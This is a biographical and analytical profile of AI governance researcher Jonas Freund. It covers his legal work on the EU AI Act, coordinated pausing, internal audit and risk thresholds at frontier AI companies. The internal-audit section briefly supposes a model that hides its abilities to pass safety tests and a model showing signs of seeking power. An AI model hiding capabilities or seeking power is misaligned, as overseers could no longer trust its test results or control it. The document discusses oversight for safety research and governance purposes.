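# Jonas Freund (formerly Jonas Schuett): from AI law to risk management at frontier AI companies

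## Education, career and present role

Jonas Freund is a German-trained lawyer who studies how the companies that build the most capable AI systems manage their systems' risks, and what the law should require of these companies. He is a Senior Research Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, and leads its Risk Management Team. According to his GovAI profile, he also belongs to an expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sits on the board of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), has a newsletter, and regularly advises AI companies and governments.

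Much of his work is under the name Jonas Schuett, which he used until recently. GovAI's old Jonas Schuett page is now headed Jonas Freund and describes the same career. LawAI's *Jonas Freund* page includes *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2021), a paper he published as Schuett. The OECD's *Jonas Schuett* page still uses the earlier name, and Goethe University Frankfurt, where he took his doctorate, spells it Schütt. ("Ue" is the usual way to write the German "ü" without the umlaut.)

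### From law to AI policy

Freund earned a law degree at Heidelberg University and studied economics at the University of Zurich, though the OECD mentions no degree from Zurich. He then worked as a consultant at KPMG, an accounting and advisory firm, according to his short autobiography on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. His user name there is jonasschuett. He gives no dates for these early steps.

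In the same autobiography, he wrote that he was particularly interested in what AI companies could learn from banks about managing risk. That interest explains much of his later work. He has more often asked who inside the company is responsible for noticing a risk and who checks that person's work, questions banks have long had to answer, than how an AI system affects the people it makes decisions about. Lawyers who come to AI from data protection or human rights tend to start with those effects.

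He also helped found the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research organisation later renamed the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). It published a research agenda, *Legal Priorities Research*, in January 2021, and Freund posted about the agenda on the forum. GovAI says he helped found the institute, and the OECD lists him only as a former Research Fellow there, so the size of his role in the founding is unclear. He is still a non-executive member of its board, helping to oversee the institute without running it, and LawAI also lists him as a research affiliate.

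Freund has worked on AI policy inside a developer and inside a government, and his papers make recommendations to both. He was a Policy Research and Intelligence Intern on the public policy team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He also advised on AI regulation as an Expert Advisor (Artificial Intelligence) at the UK Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates policy across the British government. GovAI places both posts before his arrival there, but again gives no dates. The job titles give little indication of what he did or what came of it, and an internship is a modest credential.

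He joined GovAI as a Research Fellow and later became a Senior Research Fellow. For a time he had three affiliations. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, his analysis of a central article in the European Union's AI law, lists them as GovAI in Oxford, the Legal Priorities Project in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the law faculty in Frankfurt.

### The doctorate

Freund wrote his doctoral thesis in Frankfurt alongside his other jobs. It is almost certainly *Towards Risk Based AI Regulation*, which Goethe University Frankfurt lists under the name Jonas Schütt among the completed dissertations on the page of Prof. Dr. Tobias Tröger, who supervised it. The name, faculty and subject all fit. The list gives no dates. Older biographies describe the doctorate as unfinished, but in 2026 GovAI credits him with the degree.

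Risk-based regulation means, roughly, that the law sets stricter requirements for activities that could do more harm. It was already a keyword of his 2021 paper on the scope of AI regulations, so the theme has been part of his legal work since early on.

Tröger, who supervised Freund's thesis, specializes in business law rather than technology law. He holds a chair in private, commercial and business law, and Goethe University Frankfurt lists his main fields as corporate law, banking regulation and contract law. He assesses legislation by its consequences, using models from the social and cognitive sciences, and welcomes theses on the border between law and economics. His other doctoral students wrote about the joint supervision of European banks, planning for a bank's failure, and conflicts of interest between a company and its controlling shareholder. Freund's is the only completed thesis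 on Tröger's list that is about AI.

He therefore trained among people who think about boards, supervisors and incentives. It is unclear from the titles alone whether his interest in banks led him to Tröger or Tröger led him to the subject. His formal training is in law, with some economics, and his biographies list no degree in computer science or engineering. This matters little for a paper on how to interpret a statute, but it matters more when a proposal depends on whether anyone can reliably measure a model's abilities. In those cases, much depends on his co-authors and the experts he surveys.

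### GovAI and its vocabulary

GovAI is a charity under US tax law, with a British subsidiary. Its *Team* page lists about sixty staff, including Freund as one of four Senior Research Fellows. Its researchers write about AI regulation, the internal policies of AI companies and the technical side of governance. They also run surveys and answer government consultations. Freund's work leans towards the first two subjects. Of the 22 featured publications on his profile, GovAI files nine under AI regulation and seven under "AI Lab Policy", its label for what companies do voluntarily.

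Most of this work concerns *frontier AI*, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. GovAI uses nearly the same words in its summary of *From Principles to Rules*, a paper by Freund and colleagues on how to regulate such models. The definition is relative, so an unchanged model can drop out of the category when a competitor releases a better one. It also doesn't cover whether a frontier model is dangerous, which the companies mostly assess themselves through testing.

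A company sets out its approach to that testing in a *safety framework*, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. One example is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Freund's profile features a GovAI commentary on the policy's third version. Because companies write these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them, a good part of Freund's research is about how an outsider could tell a strong framework from a weak one, and how anyone could check that a company follows the one it has published.

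### Collaborators

Freund rarely writes alone these days, and three colleagues from GovAI recur among his co-authors.

Markus Anderljung is the most prominent of them. He is now Principal Researcher at GovAI; an older profile, GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*, has him as Director of Policy and Research. He too spent time at the Cabinet Office, on secondment as a Senior AI Policy Specialist, and he was one of the vice-chairs who drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Twelve of the 22 publications on Freund's profile also appear on Anderljung's. Four of the twelve are responses to US government consultations. The others are:

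- *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a 2023 survey of experts (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks)
- *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, on how much risk is acceptable
- *From Principles to Rules*, on how specific regulation should be
- *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*
- *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, on reports in which a developer argues that its system is safe enough
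- *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, on firms that modify other companies' models
- *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, on companies that judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already there
- *Frontier AI Auditing*, on outside checks of developers' safety claims

Leonie Koessler's background is closest to Freund's. She passed the first German state examination in law after studying at Humboldt University in Berlin, took a master's degree in law at King's College London, and worked for the German government before joining GovAI. Her GovAI biography, *Leonie Koessler*, written while she was there, lists her subjects as frontier AI regulation and risk management, especially the EU's AI Act and risk thresholds. She was also a research affiliate at LawAI. She is no longer on GovAI's staff list. She and Freund wrote *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies*, which reviews techniques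 from other dangerous industries, and she co-wrote the papers on risk thresholds, on principles and rules, and on safety cases.

Ben Garfinkel is GovAI's Executive Director and sets its direction. His background differs from Freund's: he studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale and then international relations at Oxford, and has worked on the causes of war and the difficulty of forecasting risks from technology. GovAI's profile of Garfinkel and Freund's profile have two papers in common, the 2023 expert survey and *From Principles to Rules*.

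Because of these overlaps, agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had written them. For example, Freund, Koessler and Anderljung worked on both a paper on safety cases and a paper on risk thresholds, so where the two agree, they are not independent opinions.

### Advice to governments and companies

Freund heads GovAI's risk management team, which GovAI used to call a "workstream". He also runs the *AI Risk Management Newsletter* and serves on the OECD's Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability. The OECD classes him as a representative of academia, a slightly awkward label because he works at an independent institute and also advises the industry. His OECD entry carries a disclaimer that his views are not OECD policy.

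His advice to governments is easier to examine because some of it is public. An early example is GovAI's response to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the first draft of its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to handling AI risks. jonasschuett summarised the response's main recommendations on the forum. GovAI wanted NIST to put more emphasis on unlikely but very severe harms, above all catastrophes for society as a whole. It proposed a new heading for misuse and abuse, and a new guiding principle on alignment with human values and intentions. It also asked NIST to revise the framework frequently, and suggested that organisations set up an internal audit function, a team that would keep checking whether the framework had made them better at managing risk.

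That last suggestion draws on Freund's background in banking law, and he later wrote a separate paper on internal audit. The other suggestions are closer to common concerns about advanced AI. Freund and his colleagues submitted three more consultation responses: one to the White House science office on national priorities for AI, one to the US telecommunications agency NTIA on accountability, and a second to NIST on its tasks under a presidential order on AI. These responses are good evidence of what they wanted, but not that the agencies listened, since anyone may submit one.

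Much less is publicly known about his work for companies. GovAI states in his profile that he "regularly advises frontier AI companies and governments", but does not name the companies, describe his advice or mention whether they pay him. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether his advice has changed any company's safety framework.

Someone who talks to companies regularly is more likely to know which proposals they could carry out. The drawback is that Freund assesses the published policies of the same small group of companies that he might be advising. GovAI also has close ties to one of them, Google DeepMind. GovAI's founder and former director, Allan Dafoe, is now Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance there, and GovAI lists him and three other people who work there among its affiliates. These connections are a reason to prefer those of Freund's findings that a reader can check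 against a statute, a survey table or a company's own published text, though they don't show that any paper is slanted.

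## Legal work on AI regulation and coordinated pauses

Freund's legal papers are the easiest part of his work to check, because legislators have since settled some of the questions he wrote about. He was the sole author of two of the four papers discussed here, both written while the EU was still drafting its AI Act. He wrote the other two with colleagues, on how detailed frontier AI regulation should be and whether competing developers could jointly pause work when a model turns out to be dangerous.

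### What an AI law should cover

Freund's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* argues that legislators shouldn't use the term "AI" to define what a regulation covers. Companies need to know whether a regulation applies to their products, so the term would need a good legal definition, and Freund doubts that one exists.

He sets six tests for a legal definition, taken from EU and US law and from good drafting practice. The definition must not cover harmless cases, because EU law may not go further than its aims require. It must not miss harmful ones, or the law won't work. It has to be precise and understandable, so that people know their duties. Officials should be able to apply it with the information they normally have, and it should remain usable as technology changes.

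Existing definitions of AI clearly pass only the last test. If AI is defined as a system that achieves goals in the world, the law covers game-playing programs, which don't need regulation. The law may also miss a self-driving car that fails to achieve its goals because it is bad at spotting pedestrians. Definitions that refer to human intelligence are no better, because people disagree about what that is.

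Freund would start from the risk a law is meant to reduce and then name its causes. These can be technical approaches (how developers build a system), applications (what people use it for) or capabilities (what it can do). Schuett rates each option against the six tests:

| Test | The term "AI" | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out harmless systems | No | No | Yes | No |
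| Includes all harmful systems | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

He admits that the ratings are subjective. Because no single option passes every test, he recommends combining them, for example in a law on law enforcement facial recognition systems that use supervised learning (training on examples that people have labelled). Such a law would cover police software that was trained on labelled photographs and matches faces from street cameras against a watchlist, but not face unlock on a phone.

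But if the vendor retrains the software with a method that needs no labels, the law no longer applies, even though the police can still arrest the wrong person. Each added condition narrows a definition, so combining conditions excludes more harmless systems but also misses more risky ones. Dropping the technical condition would fix this example, but the law would then only regulate a use.

Freund spends more time on the objection that courts deal with vague words all the time. He replies that "AI" is unusually vague, and that leaving the definition to judges only passes the problem to them. He concedes that this is partly a matter of legal tradition, since lawyers from civil-law countries, like him, tend to prefer definitions written into the statute.

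The EU used the term "AI" anyway. Its 2021 draft defined AI as software built with any technique on one list, and applied the strictest duties to uses on another list. Freund called the term an "empty shell" in that draft and thought the approach was close to his own, though he wanted the draft to distinguish between techniques and to mention capabilities. The legislators instead dropped the list of techniques. The Act published in 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition is flexible but not very precise, and in February 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on which software falls outside it, which supports Freund's complaint about vagueness. Still, the EU definition handles the police example better than his sample law does, because it doesn't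 depend on how the vendor trained the software.

His paper also considers artificial general intelligence. Nobody can list all the uses of a system that can do almost anything, so he suggested that the law might focus on capabilities, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly. The EU partly adopted this approach. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. In practice, the first filter is the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. This amount is easy to check, but *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that computation is only a proxy for capabilities, which are only a proxy for risk.

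### Managing the risks of high-risk systems

Schuett's *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* goes paragraph by paragraph through the 2021 draft of Article 9, the Act's central provision on risk management. Article 9 applies to providers, roughly those who market an AI system under their own name after developing it or having it developed. Providers outside the EU must also comply if they sell the system in the EU or if someone uses its output there. The article covers only high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applications, and a model isn't covered just because it is powerful.

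Freund sees the article as a backup. The Act has other requirements for high-risk systems, for example on data and human oversight, and some risks will remain even if a provider meets them all. Article 9 requires the provider to find those risks and deal with them:

1. Identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. Estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Problems that come to light after the product's release count as well.
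3. Reduce any risk that is not acceptable, if possible by changing the design, otherwise with safeguards, and also by informing or training users. If a language model produces toxic text, for example, the provider could fine-tune it and then filter what it writes.
4. Assess the remaining risk and repeat the process until it is acceptable.

The provider must also test the system before release. Freund considers two rounds of the whole process the bare minimum, one during development and one before deployment. He concludes that if nothing reduces the risk to an acceptable level, the provider has to stop development and deployment. The draft doesn't say this, but he calls it a logical consequence of the process. His inference seems right, though a provider's lawyers would surely point out that the draft has no explicit requirement to stop.

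Freund found several terms unclear. "Risk analysis" normally includes estimating the risk, but the draft lists that as a separate step. The draft doesn't define "known" or "foreseeable". Freund proposes that a known risk is one the provider could have discovered with reasonable effort, so that ignorance is no excuse. For foreseeable risks he suggests a rule of thumb: the worse the possible harm, the harder the provider must look for it. He leaves open whether Article 9 protects individuals or only the public. If it protects individuals, an injured person could sue more easily in some countries, including Germany.

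The hardest term to define is "acceptable". Freund borrows a definition from an international safety standard, which refers to the current values of society, and admits that nobody has worked out how to turn those values into thresholds. Until official standards give more guidance, he writes, providers will have to use their own definitions or popular ones from others. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that the Commission's draft, which told providers to reduce risks as far as possible, was unworkable if read strictly. They prefer a test of reasonableness that weighs costs against benefits, with guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected. This is a fair objection to letting providers define acceptable risk themselves, since they profit from a lenient definition.

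Freund predicted that Article 9 would not change much, and he was right about its structure. The adopted text refers to "reasonably foreseeable" risks, a slight improvement, and still requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". It also limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, a restriction Freund had noted in the member state governments' proposals.

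On a smaller point, the draft required tests against "preliminarily defined" metrics, which he took to mean that the metrics were provisional. The final text uses "prior defined" instead, so the provider has to set them beforehand.

He had also asked for three amendments:

- a passage on who inside the company is responsible for what
- a duty to check whether the risk management system works, most obviously through internal audit
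- a clarification that the article is about risks to individuals, groups and society, and not only risks to the provider

The adopted article includes neither of the first two, though the Act covers staff responsibilities elsewhere and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes assurance for the board. The article partly includes the third, since it now mentions health, safety and fundamental rights.

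Enforcement relies mostly on fines. The draft set the maximum at €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the adopted Act lowered this to €15 million or 3%. Freund expected actual fines to be far smaller, as they have mostly been under the EU's data protection law. He also mentioned civil claims by business partners or injured people, and claims by a fined company against the manager responsible.

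Nobody has had to pay so far because the risk management duty doesn't apply yet. Freund expected that providers would have to comply by early 2025, or by 2026 if governments got the longer transition they wanted. The Act as adopted set the date at August 2026, but the EU later postponed it. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the listed high-risk uses now have until December 2, 2027, and the risk management duties are unchanged. For other high-risk systems, the date is August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the reform "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says it mainly bought time. Because of the delay, no court or regulator has had occasion to test Freund's interpretation on a provider in breach.

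### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, released in 2024 and later revised, Schuett and colleagues ask whether principle-based or rule-based regulation suits frontier AI. Principle-based regulation states a broad goal, using words such as "acceptable", and lets the company work out how to reach it. Rule-based regulation prescribes the conduct itself. For example, "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, while a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule.

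A duty to test models for dangerous capabilities could be written as a principle that developers must use adequate testing methods, or as a rule that specifies which tests to run, how and when. With a rule, developers know in advance what is enough, and anyone can check whether they complied. But a model can pass every prescribed test and still be dangerous if the tests are out of date, and a company may design its product just to pass them, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. A principle doesn't go out of date as easily, but someone has to judge what "adequate" means each time, which costs more and leaves room for arbitrary decisions.

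Most laws mix abstract and specific requirements, so Schuett and colleagues ask how specific each requirement should be for nine safety practices from a British government paper. They argue that requirements for testing should stay abstract for now, because there are no established best practices and the results depend heavily on how skilfully the tester draws out what a model can do. Requirements for preventing misuse should also stay abstract, since the best techniques keep changing. Rules on what developers must report about their models can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what they need to ask for and companies have reasons to keep it secret. Security requirements fall in between.

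For frontier AI as a whole, they recommend starting mostly with principles and adding rules as good practice becomes clearer. They also recommend supervising developers closely and building up the regulator's expertise immediately. The supervision would be fairly intrusive. Developers might have to submit a safety case before deploying a system, outside experts would check their claims, and some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices.

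The chapter bases this on seven stated assumptions. Most are easy to accept: the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are young, developers are best placed to improve them but have the wrong incentives, regulators know too little, and a few very rich companies can tolerate legal uncertainty. The most important assumption is that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules for them, which Schuett and colleagues think is significantly harder.

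That may be true in general, as it is easier to review a bridge design than to produce one, but it is less obvious for testing AI models. The same chapter says that a developer's own staff are better placed than anyone else to find out what their model can do. If so, an outsider may not be able to tell whether they tried hard enough. A regulator that can't tell has little choice but to accept the company's word, and the principle then amounts to self-regulation, which the chapter rejects. The chapter proposes that the regulator bring in independent experts while it trains its own, and that it have powers to demand information and correct bad practices. This could work if there are enough experts and they don't depend on the companies for their income. If the regulator stays weak for years, a crude rule that it can enforce may be better than a principle that it can't. The authors accept that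 a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions fail.

They point to American nuclear regulation, which began with detailed rules and moved towards principles after the rules proved burdensome and failed to prevent major accidents. They note that the comparison is imperfect because the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did.

Recent law has mostly followed the order they suggest, though that doesn't prove it was the right one. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but largely let them decide its contents. The US federal government went the other way in January 2025, when President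 Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The chapter had cited that order's reporting duties as an example of requirements that could be specific.

### Pausing together

On Freund's reading of Article 9, a provider that can't make its system safe enough has to stop, but its competitors can carry on. Safety frameworks have the same problem. Schuett and colleagues describe a typical one as including a promise to pause if the company can't put the necessary safeguards in place, and a company that keeps this promise alone may simply fall behind. (Anthropic has since changed its own.) In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Freund proposed that developers should pause together:

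1. Developers, or outsiders, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and the developers put safety measures in place.
5. Work resumes only when it meets certain safety thresholds.

The scheme has four versions. Pausing can be entirely voluntary, with public pressure as the only sanction. Developers can agree among themselves to pause under set conditions. They can all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. Or the law can require both the tests and the pause.

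All of these versions face practical objections. A developer outside the scheme gains when the members pause, which is a serious weakness if that developer is close to the frontier. Members also have a reason not to look too hard for dangerous capabilities, because finding one stops their own work. The versions with a shared auditor or a legal duty handle this second problem better, because the developer no longer decides alone how thorough the tests are.

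Alaga and Freund single out antitrust law as an obstacle. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. Frontier developers are competitors, and a joint pause would make their customers wait for better products. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, although the association argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work.

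Some of the four versions are more exposed to this than others. An agreement between developers is the most obvious target. A shared auditor reduces direct contact between developers, but competitors can also make an illegal agreement through a go-between. If each company really decides for itself, there is no agreement to challenge. Companies also don't need an agreement if a statute orders the pause.

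A lawsuit filed in federal court in California on September 18, 2026 raises the same issue. Huamani (2026) describes it in the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini allege that the companies agreed to slow down AI development, which made their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide. According to the complaint, the coordination largely took place on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies asked for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development.

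The alleged deal is much looser than Alaga and Freund's scheme. Huamani describes it as concerning the general pace of progress, with no failed test to start the slowdown and no safety threshold to end it. A pause that covers only work related to one dangerous capability would restrict competition less and should be easier to defend. The plaintiffs' main argument would still apply to such a pause, because they object to competitors agreeing on restraint at all. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

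That seems to leave the purely voluntary version and the legal duty. The voluntary version still carries legal risk, because the evidence for the alleged deal is largely a set of public statements. If executives announce that they will pause when their competitors do, a plaintiff may call that an agreement too. A court might not accept that, and a complaint gives only one side of the case. Amodei had seen the difficulty, and his essay said it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them.

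## Proposals drawn from other industries

Companies that pause together risk an antitrust claim, but each can improve its own risk management without anyone else's agreement. Much of Freund's work is about how to do this. He argues that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long experience of managing serious risks, and that AI companies should copy what works there before they invent anything new. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) expect their recommendations to be obvious to risk managers in other industries, and they say that borrowed techniques won't be enough for catastrophic risks from AI.

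Aviation regulators have good statistics on accidents, but nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by AI, so practices that depend on such statistics are hard to transfer. It should be easier to transfer practices that determine who checks whose work, because executives can mislead a board about a new kind of risk as easily as about an old one. But even these need some adapting, because an auditor has to compare what a company does with a standard of good practice, and those standards are still emerging for frontier AI.

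### Internal audit and the Three Lines Model

Large companies spread risk work over several teams, such as legal, compliance and cybersecurity, which can duplicate each other's work or leave gaps. The Three Lines Model, a framework from the Institute of Internal Auditors, divides this work into three lines. The first line runs the business and is ultimately responsible for its risks. The second line gives the first line expert support, monitors it and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of senior management that tells the board whether the company's risk management works. At an AI company, the researchers who train a model could be the first line and a central risk team the second. Internal audit would check whether the risk team's reviews catch problems.

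Most listed companies use the model, and it is especially popular in finance. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI companies need the third line too. A board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but its non-executive members work part-time and depend on executives for information. The executives may report only what the board members want to hear.

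Internal audit gives the board a second source of information about risk. The chief risk officer, an executive, reports how large the risks are and what the company is doing about them. The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells the board how far it can trust that account. For example, the chief risk officer might report that a new model can't help much with cyberattacks, and the chief audit executive might add that the testers stopped too early to know.

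Schuett sees three benefits of internal audit. The first is finding practices that don't work, and his main example is safety tests. A company may never have tested for the ability that matters, or its laboratory results may be a poor guide to real use. The people who test a model during training are often the ones who built it and want to release it. Most tests also record what a model does without explaining why, so a model that could hide its abilities might pass. Internal auditors could ask how the company chose its tests, attend staff discussions of the results, and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also check whether the company follows its safety framework, even when that means stopping work.

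The second benefit of internal audit is a better-informed board, which matters more when a safety framework gives the board decisions to make. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, the board could overrule management. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's previous board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because it felt he had withheld information. Schuett uses the dismissal as a cautionary example but admits it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed.

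Third, internal audit could receive reports from whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer sees early signs that a model is seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Internal audit doesn't answer to the research lead and can go straight to the board. It is also part of the company, so the engineer doesn't have to take dangerous information outside. Schuett notes that this isn't a typical task for internal auditors.

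He also admits that internal audit has three limits. It causes friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in that work. Senior managers can also capture the auditors through informal influence, even if the auditors are formally independent. Finally, the benefits depend on the auditors' skill, and few people know both auditing and AI.

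The skills problem seems the most serious in the short term. Schuett cites research from other industries linking internal audit with better fraud prevention and financial results, but he says that no audit methods for frontier AI exist yet. Without a method, an auditor can still notice that a company skipped a test it had promised, but it is much harder to judge whether a test was any good.

In public information from 2024, he found no sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee, though he added that they might have kept such structures private or given them other names. Gomez, Buick and colleagues described a similar gap in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025). They found that developers paid for outside tests of particular models and for security certificates, but there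 was little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

Gomez and colleagues also address practical questions that Schuett had left open. Auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or the company's governance (such as who can stop a release). Auditing the model examines the danger most directly, but it delays releases the most and its findings go out of date fastest. Governance changes slowly, so findings about it last longer. By the figures they cite, a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly auditor would find about three new ones at each audit. They see advantages in a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. This would help with the skills shortage, and the company could still limit who sees its most sensitive information.

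The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives its signatories a reason to settle these questions. According to Gomez and colleagues, Commitment 8 of the code requires a company to make someone responsible for assessing whether it manages systemic risks adequately, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. But the company can choose the assessor. An internal audit team would qualify, and an outside firm might too, so the code doesn't require Freund's third line.

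### Techniques for assessing risk

Internal auditors can check a company's risk assessment only if there is one, so Koessler and Freund looked for methods that AI companies could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. They found more than 100 and narrowed them to ten, excluding methods that cover only business risks or neglect unlikely disasters, and many that deal with routine human errors or hardware failures. Three of the ten help a company identify risks, five help it analyse them, and two help it decide whether a risk is acceptable.

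Bow tie analysis is one of the simpler techniques. The company draws a diagram shaped like a bow tie, with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. It then adds controls that should stop each cause from leading to the event, and controls that should limit the damage afterwards.

Koessler and Schuett apply it to customers who get around the limit on how many requests they may send to a model. They might open several accounts, steal other users' access keys, or use one key on many devices at once. Identity checks and a cap on devices per key could help prevent this. If customers beat the limit anyway, they could collect enough of the model's answers to train a model of their own. The company could respond with automatic alerts for unusual use, human review and account suspensions.

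Drawing this makes gaps easier to see. For instance, a cap on devices per key doesn't stop a customer who opens twenty accounts. But the method treats each cause as a separate chain of events, so it is a poor fit for problems such as competitive pressure, where causes reinforce each other. It often only records what the staff already knew, and it doesn't show how likely any of these events is.

For estimating likelihoods, the review strongly recommends the Delphi technique, in which experts make forecasts separately, read each other's anonymous reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds. This usually produces better near-term forecasts than an unstructured group discussion. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, in which experts forecast the future of the American mental health profession over 30 years and judged 14 of 18 scenarios correctly. That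 study is little evidence of how well the technique works for an event that has never happened, which the review calls especially hard to forecast.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Once a company has estimated a risk, it needs to know whether that risk is too high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries judge this using risk thresholds, which are limits on acceptable risk, stated as the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

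AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. It is easier to test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a biological weapon than to estimate how many people will die because of it. But a company that picks a threshold by intuition doesn't know how much risk it is accepting.

Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds:

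1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Map the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to harm.
3. Estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down.
4. Use that level as the capability threshold, and test models against it.

Most decisions then depend on the capability tests. Companies may also compare a risk estimate directly with the limit before a big decision, but only as one consideration among several.

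As an invented example, suppose the limit for a certain disaster is a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. The company estimates that, once a model reaches a certain ability, criminals will use it in five attempts a year to cause the disaster, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly risk is then about 5 in 10,000, five times the limit. Safeguards that stop 90% of the attempts reduce the risk to 0.5 in 10,000, half the limit. The company therefore sets its capability threshold at that ability and requires those safeguards for any model that reaches it.

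Now suppose the estimated chance of success was ten times too low. Each attempt then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and the yearly risk with safeguards is 5 in 10,000, which is again above the limit. The safeguards would have to stop 98% of attempts to bring the risk down to the limit.

The company wouldn't discover the mistake from experience any time soon. The chance of ten years without the disaster is about 99.5% if the company was wrong and 99.95% if it was right, so a decade without one is almost no evidence of which is true. The lack of historical data is therefore a serious problem for borrowed thresholds. Koessler and colleagues call the difficulty of estimating risk the main argument against their proposal, and suggest collecting data on near misses and small harms. In the invented example, failed attempts would be much more informative than the absence of a disaster.

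The paper also warns that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different people estimate each step of a biological attack, from idea to release, so that nobody can easily influence the total. On the other hand, a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it found is acceptable. Limits for different dangers can also use the same unit, such as expected deaths, which helps a company divide its safety spending sensibly between protection against cyberattacks and protection against biological weapons.

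Other industries can't supply the risk threshold for AI. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and colleagues found acceptable yearly likelihoods from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and the activity. Koessler and colleagues want regulators to set the thresholds eventually, because the choice involves judgements about the value of lives that a company has no special right to make. For now, they recommend that thresholds only inform decisions. This seems sensible, but it leaves companies a lot of discretion, since a company that exceeds a threshold can say the risk estimate was unreliable.

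### Outside scrutiny

That discretion is a reason to want a check from someone the company doesn't employ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) says internal audit alone is too close to the company to provide credible assurance. Freund is one of the report's 48 authors, who don't necessarily all endorse every claim, but this one fits his earlier warning that managers can capture internal auditors.

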